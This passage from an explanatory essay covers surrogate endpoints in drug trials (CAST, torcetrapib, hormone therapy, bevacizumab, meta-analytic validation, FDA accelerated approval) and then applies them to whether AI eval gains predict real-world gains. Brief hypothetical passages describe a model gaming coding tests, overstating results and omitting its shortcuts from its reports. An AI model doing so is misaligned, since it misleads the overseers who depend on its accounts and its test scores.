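The investigators continued testing moricizine, which had not yet shown a clear effect on deaths, in a successor trial called CAST-II. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who received a placebo or nothing. For the long-term phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily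 produce. Three drugs had now suppressed premature beats with no sign of a survival benefit, which raised doubts about the surrogate itself.

### Cholesterol, bone density and tumor growth

HDL, or "good" cholesterol, seemed a promising target for heart drugs. Journal Watch explains that people with low HDL have more coronary events even when a statin has brought their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, under control. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes a trial that randomly assigned 15,067 high-risk patients to a statin with or without torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. But 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib had a major cardiovascular event,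 compared with 5.0% of those on the statin alone, and 1.2% died, compared with 0.8%. The investigators stopped the trial after a median of 550 days instead of the planned average of four and a half years.

Nobody has established what caused the deaths. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which seemed a likely explanation, and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Among patients on the drug, those whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often (0.9%) than the rest (1.5%). This comparison does not rule out blood pressure as the cause, because the rise was not randomly assigned, and patients with failing hearts may have been less able to raise their blood pressure.

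A related drug, evacetrapib, more than doubled HDL and lowered LDL by about 31%. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that after a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% on placebo had had a cardiovascular event. The drug caused no noticeable harm, but the large rise in HDL brought no visible benefit either. A third drug of this type, anacetrapib, reduced coronary events by 9% in a trial of about 30,000 patients. Its effect on harmful cholesterol could explain a benefit of that size without any contribution from HDL.

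Hormone therapy also improved blood lipids. Women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease than women who did not, and doctors thought the lipids might be the reason. The Women's Health Initiative (2002) randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. In a subsample, hormones lowered LDL by 12.7% and raised HDL by 7.3% relative to placebo. After an average of 5.2 years, 164 of the 8,506 women on hormones had had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 122 of the 8,102 on placebo. The *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates of events in the two arms over time, was 1.29, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. In the final analysis it was 1.24, and the lower end of the interval was 1.00, so the evidence of harm to the heart is weaker than in CAST. The trial clearly did not show the expected protection. Women who chose hormones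 had probably been healthier from the start, which could explain why they had less heart disease.

Fluoride stimulates bone growth, so it seemed a natural treatment for osteoporosis, in which bones lose density and break easily. DeMets summarizes a trial in which Riggs and colleagues gave 202 postmenopausal women calcium plus either fluoride or a placebo, assigned at random. Fluoride increased bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% at the top of the thighbone. But the denser bone in the spine was apparently no stronger. Women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo, and density fell by 4% in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly compact outer bone.

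In cancer trials, the usual surrogate is *progression-free survival*, the time until the tumor grows or the patient dies. The drug bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumors use to attract blood vessels. In the trial E2100, 722 women with advanced breast cancer received chemotherapy with or without bevacizumab, and the drug extended median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use in 2008 because of the delay in progression and withdrew approval in 2011, after further trials had found smaller delays and no survival benefit. A pooled analysis of E2100 and two later trials, with 2,447 patients in all, found a hazard ratio for death of 0.97 (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.08). A small survival benefit is still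 possible, but it would be far smaller than the doubling of progression-free survival had led people to hope.

### Fleming and DeMets's causal diagrams

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Thomas Fleming and David DeMets used causal diagrams to explain such failures. In the ideal diagram, both the disease and the treatment affect T only through S. Four other diagrams show departures from this ideal.

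| Reason for failure | Effect on the inference from S to T | Most plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| S is off the causal path: the disease affects S and T separately | S improves but T doesn't change | HDL in the evacetrapib trial |
| The disease harms patients by several paths, and the treatment acts only on the one through S | T improves less than S suggests | Bevacizumab |
| S misses the path that the treatment uses | T improves but S hardly changes | Gamma interferon |
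| The treatment has effects of its own, apart from the disease process | T may get worse while S improves | Encainide and flecainide, torcetrapib, hormone therapy, fluoride |

Several cases fit more than one row. Premature beats may be mainly a sign of a scarred heart, in which case suppressing them would leave the scar and the danger in place. One later analysis of CAST supports this, finding that placebo patients with more frequent premature beats were no more likely to die, although the way the trial selected its patients could have hidden a relationship. But removing a harmless sign of disease would not cause extra deaths, so encainide and flecainide must have done something else to the heart, such as making a dangerous rhythm more likely when the blood supply fails. Similarly, the evacetrapib result suggests that raising HDL does little for patients, while torcetrapib's harm probably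 came from some other action of the drug.

Hormone therapy probably did harm by promoting blood clots. It roughly doubled the rate of clots in the lungs, and clots also cause heart attacks. Fluoride seems to have damaged the structure of bone while adding to its mass. The explanation for bevacizumab is less clear. Tumors may grow in other ways once the drug has cut off some of their blood supply, but the drug's toxicity, or the treatments patients received after progression, could also have reduced a survival benefit.

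The heart failure drug milrinone is one of the treatments that had harmful effects of their own. DeMets notes that it improved cardiac output, exercise tolerance and symptoms. But in a trial of 1,088 patients with severe heart failure, it increased deaths by 28%.

Researchers may also reject a useful treatment if it works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. The clearest case is gamma interferon, which prevented infections without improving the laboratory measure of immune function. Measuring too early can lead to a similar mistake. DeMets describes a trial of 1,441 people with diabetes in which tight control of blood sugar at first seemed to worsen damage to small vessels in the eye, but reduced visual impairment over an average of six years.

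Vesnarinone, another heart failure drug, seemed to be a further example until a larger trial reversed the result. In the first trial, a 60 mg dose had no effect on symptoms or exercise tolerance, but 13 of 239 patients on it died, compared with 33 of 238 on placebo. In the second, which had 3,833 patients, the same dose increased deaths from 18.9% to 22.9%. The first trial's result was in the wrong direction even though it measured the true endpoint, presumably because it recorded only 46 deaths.

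A behavioral fix for an AI model could fail in each of these ways. It may teach the model only to leave test files alone, as in the earlier example. The model may have several reasons for overstating results, and the fix may remove only one. A fix that made the model more candid in long reports might not change its coding test results at all. Finally, the fix might have a separate harmful effect, such as teaching the model to omit its shortcuts when it reports what it did. Only this last failure would make the model behave worse than before on hard-to-oversee tasks, and its coding test results would still improve.

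### The surrogate paradox

In the earlier example of the surrogate paradox, a side effect lowered every treated patient's chance of a good T by 15 percentage points, so T got worse even though S improved. The full figures for 1,000 patients in each arm are below.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good S | 400 | 600 |
| Good T among them | 320 (80%) | 390 (65%) |
| Patients with a poor S | 600 | 400 |
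| Good T among them | 180 (30%) | 60 (15%) |
| Good T in the whole arm | 500 (50%) | 450 (45%) |

The treatment leaves 50 fewer patients in every thousand with a good T, even though patients with a good S are 50 percentage points more likely to have a good T in each arm. An analyst who combined the arms would find a good T in 71% of patients with a good S and 24% of the rest, and might take this as strong support for the surrogate.

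The change in T has two parts:

change in T = (gain in S × difference in T between good and poor S) − side effect = (0.20 × 50) − 15 = −5 points

The drug does net harm once its side effect exceeds 10 points. For a drug with twice the effect on S, that threshold would be 20 points, so a large improvement in S gives some protection, but only against side effects of limited size. The problem does show up in the proportion explained. The effect on T is −5 points before adjustment for S and −15 after it, so the proportion is 1 − (−15)/(−5) = −2. A negative proportion would alert any analyst, but calculating it requires data on T.

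*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible causes, following work by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. One is a harmful side effect, meaning a direct effect of the treatment that opposes its effect through S. Another is a common cause of S and T that the analysis leaves out. People with strong hearts might have both a high S and long lives, even though S itself does slight harm. S and T would then rise together across patients, but a drug whose only effect was to raise S would shorten lives.

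The third cause is that the treatment may improve S in some patients while T depends on S in others. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, a treatment turns a poor S into a good one in 30 whose T does not depend on S, and a good S into a poor one in 10 whose T does. The share with a good S rises by 20 points, but T gets worse in 10 patients and better in none, even though a good S never harms anyone. Similarly, a fix could raise a model's average score on coding tests and still do harm elsewhere, if it improved the model's conduct on tasks where that conduct has little effect elsewhere and worsened it on a few where the effect is large.

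### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, named the paradox and looked for conditions that rule it out even when S and T have unmeasured common causes. Roughly, the paradox cannot occur if the treatment affects T only through S and if, among patients who are alike in those common causes, the treatment never shifts S downward and a higher S never makes T worse on average. None of these conditions can be fully checked, because the first requires that the treatment has no other route to T and the other two involve causes that nobody has measured.

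Later work by Wu, He and Geng (2011) and by VanderWeele (2013) gives conditions in terms of what a trial can record:

1. The treatment shifts S upward. For every level s, at least as many treated patients as control patients have an S above s.
2. Among control patients, average T does not fall as S rises.
3. At every level of S, average T is at least as good for treated patients as for control patients.

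The proof takes two steps. The first replaces each treated patient's T with the average T of control patients who have the same S, which by condition 3 cannot raise the overall average. The second changes the mix of S values to that of the control arm, which by conditions 1 and 2 cannot raise the average either. The result is the control arm's average T, so the treated arm's must have been at least as high. Unlike the surrogacy criterion, condition 3 allows the treatment to have an extra effect as long as it does no harm. The example in the table meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because 65% is below 80% and 15% is below 30%.

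A trial that records only S can test condition 1, and earlier studies of patients on the control treatment can test condition 2. Testing condition 3 requires measuring T in patients who have taken the new drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Before CAST, heart rhythm recordings could show that encainide suppressed premature beats, and follow-up of untreated patients had linked those beats to deaths. Researchers could find out that condition 3 failed only by comparing deaths on the drug with deaths in a control group.

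The remaining option is to argue from treatments whose effects on T have been measured. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report VanderWeele's conclusion that studying a surrogate over multiple trials is the most effective way to assess the risk of the paradox. They also describe how to estimate the probability that the treatment in the next trial will improve S but worsen T. This probability depends on the usual size and direction of the effects on S and T, as well as on how closely those effects are correlated. Some risk remains even with a very strong correlation if treatments usually have only a small effect on T, but there may be little risk despite a weak correlation if the effects on both are usually large and beneficial.

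### Surrogates that have held up

Blood pressure is probably the best-tested surrogate in medicine. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) pooled 123 trials with 613,815 participants. Each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by about 20%, strokes by 27% and deaths from any cause by 13%. Some of the drugs in these trials make the kidneys excrete more salt, others relax the arteries, and others slow the heart. They are unlikely to share side effects, so their shared benefit most plausibly comes from the lower pressure.

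Even blood pressure has been a poor guide to the effects of particular drugs. A large American trial called ALLHAT compared doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels, with an older diuretic. Patients on doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often, although their systolic pressure was only 2 to 3 mm Hg higher, a difference small enough to make the two drugs look nearly equivalent. The investigators stopped the doxazosin arm in 2000.

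In HIV infection, the surrogate is *viral load*, the amount of virus in the blood. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva et al., 2025) calls a reduction in viral load a reliable predictor of slower disease progression and a lower risk of AIDS. One of the trials behind this view, ACTG 320 (1997), tested adding a third drug to the standard two in 1,156 patients. The three-drug combination suppressed the virus in far more patients, and 6% of those taking it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two drugs.

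The CD4 cell count also predicts who will fall ill, but it has a worse record in the same disease. DeMets describes a trial that compared the drugs didanosine and zalcitabine in 467 patients. After two months, counts were about 20 cells higher on didanosine, but 43% of patients on it died, compared with 35% on zalcitabine, a difference just short of statistical significance. The ESPRIT trial (2009) was a stronger test. It gave interleukin-2, which makes CD4 cells multiply, to about half of 4,111 patients who were already taking HIV drugs. Over a median of seven years, their counts averaged about 160 cells higher than the other patients', with no significant reduction in serious infections or deaths.

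The difference is probably whether a measurement tracks a cause of the disease or one of its effects. HIV causes the damage, so a drug that removes most of the virus removes the cause of several later problems. The CD4 count reflects one part of that damage, and interleukin-2 could raise it without repairing the rest. High blood pressure also injures arteries directly, whereas premature beats and low HDL may be mostly signs of disease elsewhere. But biological reasoning alone would have been a poor guide, because suppressing premature beats also seemed biologically sound in the 1980s. Doctors can rely on blood pressure and viral load because trials of many drugs also measured strokes, AIDS and deaths.

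LDL cholesterol falls somewhere in between. As NIH notes, many drugs that lower cholesterol also prevent heart attacks, strokes or early deaths, and the evidence for statins is extensive. But hormone therapy and torcetrapib lowered LDL without preventing these outcomes. A doctor told only that a new drug reduces LDL by 25% would need to know what kind of drug it is before predicting whether it would help.

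These cases cannot show how often surrogates fail, because trials that confirm a surrogate attract little attention, while doctors still talk about CAST decades later. Estimating the failure rate requires including all trials of a given kind, surprising or not.

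## Evidence pooled across many trials

With ten or twenty trials instead of one, researchers can plot each trial's effect on T against its effect on S and see whether the two are correlated. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) developed this idea into what is now the main method for testing surrogates.

### Trial-level and individual-level R-squared

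The method requires several randomized trials that measured both endpoints. Analysts first estimate the treatment effects separately in each trial. For patient j in trial i, they fit

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

Here μ_Si and μ_Ti are the averages in that trial's control group, and α_i and β_i are the treatment effects on S and T. The ε terms are the patient's differences from the average of their own arm.

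The analysts then treat each trial as one point, with α_i on the horizontal axis and β_i on the vertical, and fit a line:

β_i = λ₀ + λ₁α_i + error

The *trial-level R-squared* is the share of the variation in β between trials that this line accounts for. If it is 1, anyone who knows a trial's effect on S can work out its effect on T exactly. If it is 0, knowing the effect on S doesn't help. (A fuller version also uses μ_Si to predict β_i.)

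The *individual-level R-squared* is the squared correlation between ε_S and ε_T, which is the square of the adjusted association from the single-trial methods. It is high if patients who do better on S than others in the same arm also do better on T.

Buyse and Molenberghs had found the eye trial inconclusive when they analyzed it as a whole. For the new method, Buyse and colleagues treated 36 of its centers as small separate trials. The R-squared was 0.69 at the trial level (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.86) and 0.48 at the individual level (0.38 to 0.59). They judged both too low for vision at six months to replace vision at one year. In advanced ovarian cancer, they accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival after the same method gave 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level.

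Splitting a trial into centers provides more points, but every center tests the same drug, so the eye data still give no information about other drugs.

The choice of unit can also change the result. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, analyzed five schizophrenia trials in which 176 investigators had treated patients. One version of the analysis gave a trial-level R-squared of 0.96 with trials as the units and 0.59 with investigators as the units. With only five trials, a line can often fit the points well by chance. For the eye data, their most elaborate model gave 0.999, which they rejected because the calculation was numerically unstable. When they recorded only whether each patient's vision had improved or worsened, the figure was 0.38 (0.15 to 0.61).

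### Ten trials in colorectal cancer

*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) used ten trials with 3,089 patients with advanced colorectal cancer. S was progression-free survival and T was overall survival. Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* lists the effects in each trial, and the table below gives them as hazard ratios. A ratio below 1 favors the experimental treatment.

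| Patients | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 422 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 271 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 185 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 206 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 489 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 490 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 309 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 434 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 135 | 1.14 | 1.02 |

The more a treatment delayed progression, the more it usually reduced deaths. A line fitted to the logarithms of the ratios for progression and death has a slope of 0.82 and an R-squared of 0.93.

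Each ratio is an estimate, and its error can push the R-squared up or down. Random error scatters the points around the line, which makes the surrogate look worse. But if chance puts healthier patients in the treated arm, both progression and survival look better there, so the errors in the two effects tend to be correlated. In these trials, that correlation was between 0.75 and 0.85. Even if all the treatments had equally large true effects, these shared errors could make the points line up, and an association between patients' outcomes would be mistaken for one between treatment effects. A convincing test therefore needs treatments that differ in how well they work.

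After correcting for estimation error, Buyse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the effects on the two endpoints, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.04. (The interval can extend above 1, the maximum for a correlation, because it is approximate.) The estimate depends heavily on the trial in the first row, which had only 148 patients and by far the largest effects. Without that trial, the correlation fell to 0.74 (0.44 to 1.04), for an R-squared of about 0.55. The researchers found nothing wrong with the trial and kept it in the analysis.

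### The surrogate threshold effect

Suppose a new drug for advanced colorectal cancer has a hazard ratio of 0.80 for progression or death, the surrogate outcome (S). A regulator can't tell from an R-squared whether that effect is large enough to predict an effect on the true outcome (T). The *surrogate threshold effect*, proposed in Burzykowski and Buyse's 2006 paper of the same name, is the smallest effect on S from which a nonzero effect on T can be predicted with confidence.

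To find it, analysts draw a 95% prediction band around the regression line, which is the range where a new trial's effect on T should fall. For small effects on S, the band includes zero effect on T. The threshold is the point at which the edge of the band reaches zero and, beyond it, the whole band indicates a benefit. If the effect on S is known exactly, the width of the band depends on

variance of the prediction = error in the fitted line + (1 − trial-level R²) × variance of β between trials

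More trials reduce the error in the line but not the second term. A surrogate with a high R-squared can still be of little use if there are too few trials to estimate the line accurately.

For advanced colorectal cancer, the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.86. The fitted line was

log HR for death = 0.03 + 0.81 × log HR for progression or death

For the new drug, this predicts a hazard ratio for death of about 0.86, which matches the threshold only by coincidence. The drug's hazard ratio for progression, 0.80, is better than the threshold, but it is an estimate, so Buyse and colleagues require the upper end of its confidence interval to be below 0.86. A large trial with an interval of 0.75 to 0.85 would pass, but a smaller one with an interval of 0.70 to 0.91 would fail because the true effect on progression might be too weak to support a prediction.

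Without the 148-patient trial, the threshold becomes 0.77, and the drug fails no matter how large its own trial was. A regression that ignores the worst-fitting points reduces the slope to 0.45 and predicts a hazard ratio for death of 0.94. A rough calculation from the ten pairs in the table, without the correction for estimation error, puts the threshold at about 0.74. The decision here depends on one small trial and on how the analysts handled noise, even though the threshold looks like a clear rule.

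There is more evidence for early colorectal cancer, where surgeons can remove the tumor. Ten trials with 10,255 patients gave a correlation of 0.94 (0.87 to 1.01) between effects on *disease-free survival*, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and effects on overall survival. The threshold was 0.93, so a 7% reduction in the rate of recurrence or death is enough to predict a survival benefit.

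### Why a surrogate can work for patients but not for treatments

A high individual-level R-squared does not guarantee a high trial-level one. Suppose every patient in a control group lives exactly 12 months after the cancer progresses. Three drugs each delay progression by 3 months but have different effects afterwards.

| Drug | Delay in progression | Survival after progression | Change in overall survival |
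|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 12 months | +3 months |
| B | 3 months | 9 months | 0 |
| C | 3 months | 7 months | −2 months |

Within each arm, a patient's time to progression determines survival exactly, so the individual-level R-squared is 1. But all three drugs have the same effect on progression, so that effect can't be used to tell which one prolongs life. A high individual-level R-squared therefore doesn't establish that a treatment's effect on progression predicts its effect on survival, which is what the trial-level R-squared measures.

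Buyse and colleagues cite colorectal cancer trials in which patients whose tumors shrank lived longer, and in which the experimental treatments shrank significantly more tumors. But the treatments' effects on shrinkage were very poorly correlated with their effects on survival. Shrinkage was therefore a reasonable guide to a patient's prospects, but not something a regulator could use to judge a drug.

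### Dependence on the disease and the drug class

Progression-free survival predicts treatment effects well in advanced colorectal cancer but, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), has little validity in breast cancer, where bevacizumab delayed progression without a demonstrated survival benefit. Part of the reason may be how long patients live after progression. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a study of metastatic breast cancer with a median of 7.1 months to progression and 21.6 months to death. Roughly two-thirds of the survival time therefore came after progression, when later treatments could obscure or reverse a drug's early advantage. In the ovarian cancer trials, by contrast, most patients died within a year of progression.

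Results are mixed in other cancers too. In advanced stomach cancer, the GASTRIC collaboration pooled 20 trials with 4,069 patients and found only a moderate correlation between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival, too weak to validate progression-free survival as a surrogate. For head and neck cancer, Burzykowski reports R-squared values from 0.52 to 0.96, depending on the surrogate and on whether the trials tested radiotherapy or the addition of chemotherapy.

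A surrogate can also work for one class of drugs and not another within the same disease. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025) note in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins but seems less predictive with fibrates, another class of lipid-lowering drugs.

The main example, the slope of the glomerular filtration rate, is a surrogate with much better support. The rate measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and its slope is how fast it changes each year. Across 66 trials, a treatment's effect on the three-year slope predicted its effect on kidney failure and closely related outcomes with a trial-level R-squared of 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00). A treatment that improved the slope by 0.75 ml/min per 1.73 m² of body surface a year reduced the hazard of these outcomes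 by an average of 23%. The relationship has a strong biological basis, since patients cannot reach kidney failure without losing filtration. However, many drugs have an immediate effect on filtration that differs from their long-term effect, so the timing of the measurement matters.

Researchers have to decide how broadly to define a class of drugs. Pooling all drugs may hide differences between them, but analyzing each class separately may leave only three or four trials for some classes. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* uses models that let the relationship vary between classes while still using data from the other classes to estimate it for each one. This helps with classes that already have some trials, but a new class has none.

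### Baker's criteria for a new treatment

Extending a surrogate to a new treatment still takes what Buyse and colleagues call a "leap of faith". Baker (2017), in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*, set out conditions for taking that leap:

1. The *sample size multiplier* is acceptable. This is how many times more patients a trial needs to predict the effect on T from S than to measure it directly. Prediction adds uncertainty, so the multiplier is above 1, and the researchers must decide whether the time saved is worth the extra patients.
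2. The *prediction separation score* is above 1. The score divides the range of predicted effects across the earlier trials by the width of the prediction band. A score below 1 means that the surrogate can't clearly separate even the best of those treatments from the worst.
3. The new treatment works through a biological mechanism similar to that of the earlier ones.
4. Patients receive similar treatments after researchers have recorded S.
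5. There is little risk of harmful side effects after that point.

The first two criteria are calculated from past data, but the other three require judgments about the new trial, however high the R-squared is. For example, the advanced colorectal trials tested conventional chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells. Buyse and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to drugs that work differently, such as bevacizumab, and suggested checking it with trials of those drugs. The fourth criterion also means that a validated surrogate can go out of date. If doctors start giving an effective new drug after progression, the old relationship between progression and survival may no longer hold.

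The last criterion is the hardest to apply, because a trial that stops once it has recorded S will miss any later harm, such as the deaths encainide caused. An AI developer would have to make the same kind of judgment about a new behavioral fix that works differently from earlier ones.

### Levels of evidence and cut-offs

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug. In many countries, a separate health technology assessment agency then decides whether the health system should pay for it. These agencies tend to be more skeptical of surrogates than regulators are, and many use a framework from Oriana Ciani and colleagues that has three levels of evidence.

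| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A biological reason to expect S to predict T | Amyloid plaque in Alzheimer's disease |
| 2 | S and T go together in patients | Premature heartbeats and deaths before CAST |
| 1 | In randomized trials, effects on S go together with effects on T | Filtration slope and kidney failure |

For Level 1, the highest level, Weir and Taylor say that treatments that improve the surrogate must also have improved the clinical outcome across many randomized trials. Taylor and colleagues add that evidence from a different disease or drug class may not qualify.

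The framework sets no minimum strength for the association, and agencies have not agreed on one. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care counts a correlation of at least 0.85, or an R-squared of about 0.72, as high, and also considers how precise the predictions are. If a surrogate is not validated, a company can still argue from the surrogate threshold effect. If that argument fails too, the German authorities do not accept the surrogate result as proof of added benefit. The eye trial's R-squared of 0.69 is just below the German cutoff for a high correlation. The association in advanced colorectal cancer is well above that cutoff when all ten trials are included, but below it when the second-smallest trial is left out.

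In practice, agencies often accept far less evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) reviewed 47 appraisals of cancer drugs by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), published between February 2022 and May 2023. Eighteen appraisals relied on a total of 37 surrogate endpoints, usually because the trials had not yet run long enough to measure survival.

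| Best evidence offered for the surrogate | Number of surrogates |
|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
| None | 7 |

The appraisals gave a measure of association for only six surrogates and quantified the relationship with the final outcome for only two. One of these two used a threshold, where a hazard ratio of 0.77 or lower for recurrence predicted a survival benefit, and the drug had achieved 0.57. NICE recommended 15 of the 18 treatments for routine use and two more through a special fund for cancer drugs. It may have had other good reasons to do so, but weak evidence for a surrogate did not prevent approval.

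### Accelerated approval in the United States

The FDA distinguishes two kinds of surrogate. A *validated* surrogate, such as blood pressure for preventing strokes, should have enough evidence that it predicts clinical benefit to support full approval. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has plausible support but has not met that standard. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to treatments for serious diseases based on the second kind. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* explains, the manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to test for the predicted benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer does not.

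A surrogate can be called "validated" without strong evidence that it predicts patient outcomes. The FDA publishes a list of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but the list does not include the strength of the evidence for each. The Institute for Progress cites a review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis relating effects on the surrogate to effects on patient outcomes, and only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations. In cancer, the Federation of American Scientists reports that only 1 of 15 FDA validation studies found a strong correlation with overall survival.

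In 2016, Congress created a newer route that requires evidence from many randomized trials before the FDA qualifies a surrogate for general use. The FDA qualified bone density for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, twelve years after researchers began the project, although decades of trials had already measured it. The Institute for Progress objects that new surrogates must meet this high standard while older ones stay in use with little review. Even bone density's reliability as a surrogate depends on the type of drug, as the fluoride trial showed.

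### The case for provisional trust

Requiring trials to measure the true endpoint can also delay treatment or make a trial impractical. When the FDA accepted a rise in CD4 counts as grounds for approving the first antiviral drugs for AIDS, people were dying of the disease with few or no treatments available. CD4 counts later proved an unreliable guide to some treatments, but patients who were likely to die within a few years had good reason not to wait for certainty. In chronic kidney disease, the outcomes that matter may take 10 to 20 years to appear, so it is hardly feasible to wait for them in a trial of early disease.

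Long trials also affect which drugs companies develop. The Institute for Progress describes a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogates, with solid tumors, where 53% did. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study linked the difference to shorter trials and estimated that each year saved raises investment by 7% to 23%. A strict rule therefore also harms some patients because nobody develops treatments for them.

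Suppose a regulator can approve a drug now on the basis of a surrogate or wait three years for a trial that counts deaths. The drug will save 2,000 lives a year if the surrogate is right and kill 4,000 people a year if it is wrong. Over the three years, approving it now saves 6,000 lives or causes 12,000 deaths, so early approval saves lives on average if the surrogate has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. This assumes that the regulator withdraws a harmful drug as soon as the trial ends. If nobody runs the trial and the drug stays on the market for ten years, the possible loss rises to 40,000 lives, and the chance that the surrogate is right must be above about 87%.

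The case for early approval is thus much weaker without a confirmatory trial, and such a trial may be impossible to run for hard-to-oversee AI tasks. Even in medicine, where these trials are possible, they do not always happen. In 2016, against the advice of its own scientific staff, the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because the drug slightly increased a muscle protein. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three similar drugs were later approved on the same surrogate measure, and no completed study has confirmed that any of the four helps patients. Manufacturers have little incentive to finish a trial that could lead to the loss of an approval.

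Withdrawal can also be slow or never happen. The Institute for Progress cites several analyses of cancer drugs that won approval on surrogates and then showed no survival benefit in later studies. Most stayed on the market, and insurers continued to pay for them. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced amyloid plaque. But Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, covered it only for patients in approved trials, which gave the manufacturer a financial reason to measure whether the drug helped. The drug later left the market.

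## Do gains on AI tests predict gains in use?

Software companies can quickly run the kind of confirmatory trial that drug makers often put off. Their version is the *A/B test*, which randomly gives some users a changed version of a product while the rest keep the old one. Companies whose products use language models also have a surrogate, an offline test they can run before involving any users, in which the changed system does a stored set of tasks and another model grades the outputs. If gains on this test reliably predicted gains for users, companies could skip many A/B tests.

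In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) works out what evidence would justify relying on evals alone. His main example is a language model that answers customers' support requests. S is the share of sampled replies that a judge, usually another language model, marks as correctly resolving the request. T is the share of requests that are really resolved, meaning no human has to take over and the customer does not get in touch again within seven days.

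### The change to the system as the unit

Developers usually validate an offline test by checking that its judge agrees with people about individual replies, or that it ranks models the way people do. Neither check shows whether a change that raises the score will help users. A judge and a human reviewer might both prefer longer, more complete replies, even though customers stop reading them halfway and write in again.

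Schultzberg therefore treats each change to the system, such as a new prompt or a different model, as one clinical trial. As in the method that Buyse and colleagues developed for drugs, *trial-level surrogacy* means that effects on S predict effects on T across changes of the same kind.

Prentice's criteria describe *unit-level surrogacy*, and checking them requires measuring both S and T on the same unit, such as a patient. The offline test measures S on replies to stored requests, whereas T depends on what live customers do after reading other replies. No customer or reply has both an S and a T, so the criteria cannot be applied directly. Coding tests and verdicts on safety experiments have the same problem.

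Even if a company could measure both S and T on the same customers, unit-level surrogacy would not tell it which changes to release. Schultzberg proves that neither kind of surrogacy implies the other, with a counterexample in each direction. In the first counterexample, every change affects T only through S, so the surrogacy criterion holds exactly in every A/B test, but how much T moves for each one-point gain in S differs from one change to another.

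| Effect on S | Effect on T of each point of S | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the four kinds of change are equally common, half of all changes do harm, and their effects on S don't show which ones. S is therefore useless for choosing between changes, even though every change acts only through S, unlike the three cancer drugs in the earlier example, which differed in what they did after progression.

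In the second construction, every change adds the same amount to S as to T, so measuring the effect on S gives the exact effect on T. But S and T vary independently among users of the same version, so knowing which version a user has still helps to predict T after S is known. The surrogacy criterion therefore fails in every A/B test, and a company that required it would reject S even though decisions based on S would always be right for T.

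### Noise in the record of past changes

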